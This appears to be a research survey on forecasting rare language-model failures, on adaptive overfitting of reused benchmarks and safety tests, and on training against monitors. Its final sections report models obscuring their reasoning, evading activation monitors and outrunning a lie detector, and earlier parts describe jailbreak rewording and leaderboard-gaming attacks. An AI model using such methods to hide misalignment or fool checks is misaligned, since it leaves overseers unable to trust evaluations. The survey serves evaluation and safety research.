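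### Estimating rare failures directly

The probability of a particular answer is a crude measure of harm, since a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. Sampling real answers is more accurate but takes a lot of compute. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500 samples will include no harmful answers 95% of the time.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) get usable estimates of such probabilities from 500 samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that version and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure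 rate. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

For comparison, the team also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests in plain wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, although its most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 17.9% and 0.3%. Olmo therefore gave no harmful answer to most requests in 10,000 attempts, and a curve fitted to a test of 100 attempts would have had little data on harmful answers.

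Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The rewordings often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. So a request's success rate in Feng's or Biroli's formulas is an average over the wordings the attack produces, and a different source of wordings can give a very different average.

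The team could still forecast the worst case for new queries. If a share F of queries have failure rates below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries has a rate above it is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings, and the forecasts matched the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because each request had 25 versions and nearly every request would have had some in both groups.

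### Kinds of query that the test never saw

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the Gumbel-tail method a harder test, using toxic prompts from real people's conversations with chatbots. They tried to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

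They divide the forecast's error into three parts:

- **Noise from the small number of top scores.** With ten scores and the usual way of plotting them, this tends to make forecasts slightly too high.
- **Curvature.** If the true line bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction.
- **Rare kinds of query that appear in the deployment but not in the test.** These always make the forecast too low.

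In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum note that if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no method that uses only the common inputs can forecast the rare ones.

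This may explain why Jones's forecasts tended to be too high and these too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic by giving the same model the same instruction, which would leave few rare kinds of query for a small test to miss. Real conversations vary much more.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that a line through its highest test scores also predicts its highest scores in a larger set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. On the real toxic prompts, a milder version of the training cut it about threefold. The training needs examples of the rare kinds of query, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has thought of.

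### Attackers who change their queries

All of these forecasts depend on later queries coming from the same source as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change if the requests change. Jones and colleagues assume test and deployment queries follow the same distribution, and limit their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt. Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step.

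The results from Gray Swan's retrained attacker showed that a curve fitted to one attacker can't predict how well a better attacker will do. The Gumbel-tail line has the same limit, because it can only continue a pattern already in the test.

Suppose that one wording in 25 succeeds 19% of the time and the others never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random for every attempt needs 91 attempts for even odds of success. If the same wording works equally well on later requests, an attacker who remembers it needs only four attempts for each. A forecast based on the random attempts would therefore overestimate the number needed for every request after the first.

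Small changes in ordinary use can also make forecasts less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested only the mildest family of prompts in the password game and forecast the results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast by showing that test queries resemble real ones on average.

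Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. That should help with gradual changes in what users ask. It helps much less when an attacker finds a new method, because the first sign of the new method may be the failure the forecast was meant to predict.

### Experiments that would separate the curves

Feng's and Biroli's curves are hard to tell apart at 1,000 attempts. Feng's team used 159 requests. If a model behaved like the Qwen example, 11 of that many requests would remain unbroken under the log-normal curve and 18 under a fixed exponent. Chance alone could move either number by about 4. With 400 requests and 10,000 attempts, the difference is clear, with predictions of 2 and 15.

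That would take 4 million attempts if the testers made every one. If they stopped on each request at its first confirmed success, the total would fall to roughly 140,000 under the log-normal curve. A person would have to confirm those successes, especially on the hardest requests, because a single false alarm would remove a request from the part of the curve that matters most.

Researchers could look for a floor by repeating the experiment with several thousand requests. If the exponential fall still started at the same number of attempts, that would support Halder's account, but if it started after more attempts as requests were added, that would support Biroli's. The experiment should include a current commercial model and an attack that works through ordinary text, since the existing long runs have neither.

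To test forecasts for whole deployments, a developer with usage records could fit a forecast to one month's queries and compare it with the following months, rather than with a random sample from the same period. A team of attackers could also make the same number of attempts on the same model, adapting to each answer. The gap between their success rate and the forecast would measure how much the forecast misses by assuming that attackers don't adapt. No published forecast yet includes that number.

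## The case that reusing a test seldom spoils it

Developers who reuse a test while improving a model may choose models that suit its particular questions and do worse on new ones. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and adaptive data analysis is the study of how to prevent it. The danger is serious in theory, but the best-known machine learning benchmarks have held up well through years of heavy reuse.

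### How large a test has to be

Suppose a developer wants every score to be within two percentage points of the model's accuracy on new questions, with 95% confidence. If the developer lists the k models in advance, the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality show that ln(2k/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) test questions are enough. That is about 4,600 questions for one model, 13,200 for a thousand and 21,900 for a million, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of k.

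Testing more models requires a much larger test if the developer chooses each model after seeing earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that an evaluator who reports plain averages may need a test that grows in proportion to k, the number of models, which is no better than writing new questions for every model. Adding random noise to each score reduces the growth to roughly √k. A developer overfits by learning the quirks of particular questions, and the noise hides those quirks by ensuring that no score depends much on any one question, as differential privacy requires. Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the necessary test size by about 1.6 if the developer fixed the list in advance, by about 10 with noisy scores and by 100 with plain averages.

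Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that no practical method can do much better than √k in the worst case. Feldman and Steinke (2017) state in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* that this limit holds even for rough answers. The limit applies only if the data can take an enormous number of possible values or the method runs for too little time to break standard encryption. Slower methods can get close to logarithmic growth, but their running time is exponential in the number of attributes in the data.

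### A high score without any skill

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses nothing but scores. The attacker fills in a yes-or-no test at random many times, keeps the answer sheets that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Suppose three random sheets on a five-question test each get three answers right:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
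|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Sheet B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| Sheet C | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

The attacker sees only the last column and never learns which answers were right. This arrangement is lucky, but the vote still averages 65% across all possible arrangements.

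On a longer test each sheet's advantage is smaller, and the attacker makes up for this with more sheets. On 4,000 questions, the sheets that beat 50% do so by about 0.6 points on average. The majority vote should then score roughly as follows:

| Random sheets submitted | Vote's score on the test | Vote's score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
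| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |

As long as the excess is small, it grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. The attacker adapts only once, since they can submit all the random sheets before seeing any scores. Rounding the scores gives little protection, because the attack still works if the rounding errors are below 1/√n, or 1.6 points here. The attack is closely related to Dinur and Nissim's attack on databases, with the hidden answers as the secret bits and the scores as the published totals.

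Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 questions. The leaderboard used only 4,000 of them, and the attacker didn't know which. The final answer sheet scored far better than chance on the leaderboard but about 50% on the other 8,000 questions.

### Giving developers less feedback

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer can examine the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program, which handles each model as follows:

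1. It calculates the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, it returns the training score. Random noise in the threshold hides exactly where the cut-off lies.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of overfitting alarms.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

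A developer whose models do equally well on the training set and the holdout learns very little about the holdout. The number of checks can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout, as long as the number of alarms stays below roughly the square of that size.

A companion method, SparseValidate, shows why a test can be much smaller when alarms are rare. A thousand yes-or-no answers can form 2^1,000 patterns, and using the union bound to cover them all at two-point accuracy would add about 870,000 questions to the test. If the evaluator stops at the third alarm, only about 170 million patterns remain, and covering those adds about 24,000 questions.

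To guarantee errors of at most ten points over 1,000 checks with a budget of one alarm, Thresholdout's published formula requires about 1.7 million holdout items, compared with 530 if the developer had fixed the checks in advance. This overstates the real need because Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones. The method did prevent overfitting in their experiment on synthetic data.

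Another difficulty is that many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their training scores are far above their holdout scores and nearly every check would set off an alarm. But the theorem doesn't require the comparison score to come from the training data, so a developer could use a second test set that is open to inspection.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, needs no comparison score. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of five points, it can announce only about 20 new scores between 0% and 100%, however many submissions arrive. All the feedback can be reproduced from a list of which submissions set a record and what they scored. Blum and Hardt calculate that this list takes at most about 360 bits for 1,000 submissions and 580 bits for a million. About 50,000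 questions are therefore enough to keep the announced best within ten points of the truth over 1,000 submissions, and about 81,000 for a million.

The drawback is that developers get no score for a submission that fails to set a record. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this restriction gets around the worst-case limit, under which no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n² adaptive queries from n test items. That limit applies when every model must be scored accurately, but someone who runs a competition, tunes a model's settings or decides when to stop training often needs to know only which version is best.

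Ten points is a weak guarantee for a test of 50,000 questions, but the method did much better in trials. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They also strengthened the attack by keeping only the sheets that set records. Each record made the next one less likely, so there were few to combine, and the final score was inflated no more than the best of that many random guesses would be.

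They then applied the method to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the method assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

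### New images for old benchmarks

For years, researchers reused the two most popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand), without any of these protections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. They then tested about a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

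Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop on ImageNet equalled about five years of progress. With 10,000 images, sampling error was about one point at most, too little to explain the drop. Either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing older models with newer ones. Researchers had developed the newer models over more rounds of testing, so overfitting should have made the newer models' scores fall most, but those scores fell least. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1.

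The paper suggests a simple way that harder images could produce this pattern. A model's chance of classifying an image correctly depends on the gap between the model's skill and the image's difficulty. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every model, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount when converted into standard deviations with Φ⁻¹. The last column below shows the result of estimating that drop from one early network, cudaconvnet, and applying it to the others.

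| CIFAR-10 model | Rank, old → new | Old images | New images | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 31 → 31 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| cudaconvnet | 30 → 30 | 88.5% | 77.5% | (used for the fit) |
| ResNet-110 | 23 → 24 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 16 → 14 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Shake-Shake | 6 → 5 | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1 → 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

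All the predictions are within 0.6 points, so a uniform rise in difficulty can explain nearly all of the fall. That explanation also makes the figure of 1.7 weaker evidence against overfitting, because the best models scored so close to 100% on the old images that their advantage there looked small. The better evidence is that the newest models lost no more than the oldest on the adjusted scale.

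The fit is slightly worse for ImageNet. The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the original test to 44.0% on the new images. The same increase in difficulty would have taken the best model from 82.9% to 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. Overfitting might explain the 1.5-point gap, or the new images might have a different spread of difficulty.

Small choices about which images to include can change scores this much. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correctly labelled images from the same pool. The versions differed in how often paid workers had agreed that an image belonged in its category.

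| Average share of workers who chose the image | Change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

This doesn't fully explain the fall, though. Workers chose the original images 71% of the time, so by this measure even the version with the largest fall should have been slightly easier than the old test. Recht and colleagues suspect that small differences in how people labelled the images were responsible, but they didn't identify which ones.

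The rankings barely changed, so a researcher who had used the old tests to choose between models would have chosen well, but a company that had used them to promise an error rate would have been badly wrong. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place while its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. Reuse probably didn't cause that increase, but the increase would still break a safety guarantee, which is a claim about the error rate rather than the ranking.

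Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score on the original test by about the same number of points. To check, they would have needed a second test drawn from exactly the same pool of images and kept hidden for years.

### Evidence from 120 competitions

Kaggle's contests provide this kind of hidden test. The company randomly divides each contest's test data into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. Because the split is random, overfitting to the public part should show up as a gap between the two scores.

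In 2015, Dwork's team cited machine learning contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Hardt, a member of that team, later worked with Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and others to check the claim on a larger scale. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting.

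Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored on plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together almost point for point. In the exception, the organizers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Five contests, including that one, had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores. Of the other four, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, and one had data from only seven people. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

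Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the team also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of these submissions were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest, they were about one point too low, even though contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public test of only 3,171 examples. On a yes-or-no test of that size, someone who submitted the same number of random answer sheets could use the scores to build a majority vote with a public score of about 94%.

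A finer statistical test did find traces of overfitting. In most of the four largest contests, statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would produce. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as one would expect if contestants had adapted to the public scores. But the contests' test sets can be so large that a difference of a fraction of a point counts as significant. The statistical test also treats submissions as independent, although many contestants use the same software and make the same mistakes.

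Roelofs and colleagues ignored changes in rank, because ranks can change a lot without any overfitting. Suppose two models differ by 0.2 points in true accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, the worse model still has about a 19% chance of scoring higher, even if nobody has used the test before. With hundreds of contestants that close together, the final order depends partly on chance. A large reshuffle therefore doesn't show that reuse has damaged a test, and neither does a large fall in scores on new images.

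The meta-analysis also questions whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. Kaggle's contests can't show whether they do, because Kaggle restricted how often contestants could submit. Contestants also had a good reason not to overfit, since the private scores decided who won. The evidence therefore supports reuse by people who want to do well on data they haven't seen, under submission limits that slow a majority-vote attack.

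### Why ordinary reuse does so little harm

Blum and Hardt offered an explanation before most of this evidence appeared. They wrote that researchers who respond only to clear improvements "effectively simulate" the Ladder. A test that returns exact scores can then last almost as long as one that reports only new best scores, because the researchers ignore most of the extra information. This protection depends on their habits, and the test loses it if someone tracks every small rise and fall in the score and combines the results.

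Another explanation, from Mania, Miller and colleagues in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. When a developer keeps the best of many models, luck can affect the choice only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good models, any two would differ in whether they were right on about half of the 2,000 questions, and the best model scored about 3.6 points too high. If they differed on only a tenth of the questions, the best model would score about 1.6 points too high.

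A test that happens to contain many easy questions raises every model's score, so the rankings can be right while all the scores are too high. Mania and colleagues proved that a test can be reused more times when the models are similar, and confirmed that image classifiers are highly similar. They add that this similarity leaves plenty of room for progress, because two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ by 15 points in accuracy. High accuracy also helps, since a score of 98% has less than a third of the standard error of a score of 50%.

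Recht and colleagues also suggest that there may be few enough models for one test to score them all accurately, since researchers can test only those that somebody has managed to train, nearly always by similar methods on the same data. Their experiments don't favour this explanation over the Ladder. Neither similarity between models nor a limited choice of them restricts an attacker who submits random answer sheets, because any two random sheets differ on about half the questions.

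Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) examines why benchmarking has worked. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings are the field's most reliable results, and that absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, yet its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's, which agrees with the rankings on many other datasets.

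Hardt's most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web material to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Years of work on ImageNet had evidently produced designs that were better in general.

Hardt writes of the earlier benchmarks that "we got away with it mostly by sheer luck," and doesn't assume that language models will repeat this success. Developers now train models on much of the internet, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another, and a worse model can rank higher through better preparation. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Language model benchmarks also combine many tasks, and adding a weak model to such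 a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's protection can also weaken when there are many tasks, because a model has many more ways to set a record.

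## Whether safety evaluations survive reuse

Most of the reassuring evidence about reuse comes from benchmarks with one overall score, but safety tests usually have several. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a refusal benchmark from MLCommons, divides harmful requests into 12 categories, such as violent crime and hate. A developer will also want to know how often the model refuses harmless requests. Separate scores make a test more useful, but they also give developers more ways to fit a model to the test's particular questions.

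### Many ways to be best

The Ladder protects a test by announcing only clear new records, and a single score leaves room for few of them. Allouah and Duchi give an example with three models and two criteria, where lower numbers are better. The criteria could be the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of harmless ones that it refuses:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average |
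|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose developers submit the models in this order. If the leaderboard ranks by the average, B beats A by ten points and C sets no record. If users can choose their own weights, C is the best model for a user who cares only about needless refusals, so C's score has to be published too.

Allouah and Duchi then ask how many models in a row can each become the best, by a fixed margin, under some choice of weights. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the number stays modest, at most 201 with ten criteria and a margin of five points. If they can use any weighted average, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

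A developer with a long series of such models can get around the Ladder. Each model is certain to win by some margin under its own weights. The developer alters the next model so that its score shifts slightly, by an amount that depends on what they want to learn about the hidden questions. The model still wins, so the leaderboard shows its score, and the developer subtracts the predictable part. Every submission now gets an informative answer, which the Ladder was meant to prevent.

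For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, the test size has to grow with √k, as it would if every model had to be scored accurately. It doesn't take many criteria to reach that point, because log k grows slowly. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

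Withholding scores and naming only the winner doesn't avoid the √k scaling, because a developer can enter a model whose score is unknown alongside one whose score they have set, and narrow down the unknown score by repeatedly seeing which wins. These are worst-case results with unspecified constants, so the owner of a 12-category test can't use them to calculate how many submissions it can take before it becomes unreliable.

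### An attack on four leaderboards

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked two models with different strengths and submitted random rules that sent each question to one of the two. They could score these rules from published results without running either model. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), they kept the rules that had scored well and took a vote among them to decide which model should answer each question. Like Blum and Hardt's majority vote, this attack used the feedback only once, at the end.

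They compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard showed a submission's overall score only if it set a record. With per-task feedback, it showed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. A false winner is a final entry that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

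| Benchmark | Score gap, per-task | Score gap, single score | False winners, per-task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

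The score gap is the largest difference during an attack between the announced best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile over 250 trials, so a typical gap was smaller. The false winners are more worrying because they mean the wrong model came first on the test. No final entry ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

Per-task feedback produced false winners more often than a single score on all four benchmarks, but the single-score rate varied widely, with false winners in 0.8% of trials on HELM Lite and 76% on LiveBench. Requiring each announced result to lead by more than half a point cut the rates on HELM Capabilities to 66.8% with per-task feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rates further but can also hide real improvements.

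Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. Few developers would submit thousands of random combinations of two models, and the benchmarks measured ability rather than safety. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persisted on new questions.

### Private variants and a retired test

Companies choose among models by leaderboard score. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before its Llama 4 release.

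To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of that size is unremarkable. But if 27 equally good variants had errors like these, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. (Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.)

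Training on the Arena's data had a much larger effect. When the team raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

A test can also fail without anyone overusing its scores. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, served partly as a safety test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete such tasks was a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework.

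In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or exact problem details, which they must have seen in training.

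The flawed problems alone could explain why progress had slowed. If no model could pass any of those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. In a test of dangerous abilities, rejecting correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer may miss a real danger. Memorized solutions make it look more capable than it is, so the developer may be more cautious than necessary. The bad problems had been there from the start and the solutions leaked through training data, so neither fault is adaptive overfitting, and hiding or rounding the scores would not have helped.

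OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken tasks, since only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

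### Refusal tests

Nobody seems to have rerun a refusal test on fresh prompts of the same kind, as Recht's team did for ImageNet, so there is no direct measurement of how much reuse has inflated refusal scores. MLCommons could make one, because *AILuminate* uses 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential official prompts, drawn at random from the same pool. If developers had overfitted to the practice prompts, their models would do worse on the official ones, just as in Kaggle's contests. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to check for overfitting to the official set.

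The closest published comparison is hard to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of the best filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the filters may have been trained on the public prompts. But 46% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that let everything through would also have scored 39 points lower on the new set. Many of the new prompts also disguised harmful requests as business or research, which probably made them harder. One filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points.

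Some developers reuse refusal tests while improving a model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) kept its 200 harmful test prompts out of the training data, but acknowledges that earlier runs had used the same prompts for evaluation. On a test of that size, luck can make a low failure rate look much lower. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model that each answer 5% of harmful requests, the version that scores best on 200 prompts will appear to answer only about 2.4% on average, roughly half the true rate.

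Safety tests also leak into training data. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, compared the classifier's training set with six public benchmarks and found that it contained one benchmark's test questions outright. Only four of the six were still usable, and one of those had lost 149 of its 1,000 questions. The effect of this leakage is hard to measure from old scores in different papers, because those papers may not have run the tests in the same way. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39% of the code repositories for safety benchmarks ran without modification.

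### Choosing with a test and training on it

How much reuse weakens a safety test depends on whether developers use the test to choose among finished models or to shape the models. Suppose half of all candidate models are bad, and the test passes every good candidate and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 200 candidates, 100 good ones and 10 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being bad.

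A developer who discards every failure and draws a new candidate until one passes has the same 9% risk of accepting a bad candidate, however many draws it takes. Repetition helps an attacker because one success is enough. The developer also stops at the first pass, but a pass on any draw is ten times as likely to come from a good candidate as from a bad one.

This protection weakens as the candidates adapt to the test. If training teaches half of the bad candidates to pass, a passing model has a 33% chance of being bad. If they all learn to pass, the chance is 50%, the same as with no test.

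*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument for tests of whether a model is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developer intended. In its example, 10% of candidate models are aligned and the test is right 90% of the time. If the developer keeps drawing new candidates until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains a model to pass, the chance is probably still about 10%, because training may only teach a misaligned model to hide its misalignment. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the post offers the 10% as an intuition, since nobody can be sure what path training would take.

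The figure of 9% also assumes that the developer knows what share of candidates is good. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that candidates from one developer have a lot in common, so every failure is evidence that the methods behind them are poor. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that half of the candidates are good and that none are:

| Candidate that first passes | Chance it is bad, if half are known to be good | Chance it is bad, if perhaps none are good |
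|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9% | 23% |
| 2nd | 9% | 33% |
| 3rd | 9% | 47% |
| 5th | 9% | 77% |

A developer who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier candidates failed. Each failure makes it more likely that there was never a good candidate to find, even though redrawing hasn't weakened the test in this example.

The assumption that the test passes only 10% of bad candidates is also a problem. *Calibrating alignment evals* observes that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of misaligned models than if it catches 99%, and that alignment tests have no established way to measure that catch rate. If the test in the example passed 40% of bad candidates, a candidate that passed would have a 29% chance of being bad, even without any adaptation.

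The reply also argues that training on a test is sometimes worthwhile because it can produce more good models. In the example, suppose training makes the test useless but raises the share of good candidates from 50% to 95%. Then only 5% of models are bad, compared with 9% from redrawing. Training beats redrawing if it raises the share of good candidates above 91%. But the developer would need another test to check whether training had worked.

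In practice, developers usually do something in between. They use one candidate's scores to decide how to build the next, so later candidates can adapt to the test even if it never enters the training objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes between choosing among outputs from a fixed source and repeatedly revising a model or its instructions against the same scorer.

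By the union bound, choosing the best of n outputs makes a particular fault at most n times as likely, because the chosen output can have the fault only if at least one of the n does. If one output in a million has a fault that fools the scorer, the best of 100 has it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Repeated revision has no such limit, because each round starts from the result of the last. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge model's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

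### Training against a monitor

Experiments with monitors show that models can adapt to a test when they train against it. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model for writing down plans to cheat encourages it to obscure its reasoning, as summarized in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). Models can also learn to evade monitors that read their internal activity. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prevented this by adjusting the weight of the penalty or limiting how far training could move the model from its starting point.

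Hollinsworth and colleagues use a detector less directly. Their lie detector reads a model's internal activity and flags suspicious answers in the training data. A reliable but expensive labeler judges the flagged answers, and a cheap labeler that can be fooled by lies judges the rest. The model then trains on the labelers' preferences, and the training objective doesn't include the detector's verdict.

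The detector was set to catch 99% of lies. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend with size is encouraging, but if the detector had still caught 99% of lies, undetected ones could not have exceeded 1% of answers. The 99% rate measured before training no longer held, either because training had favored the lies that the detector misses or because the detector worked less well on the trained model's own answers. The simulation did build in some pressure to deceive, because the cheap labeler preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

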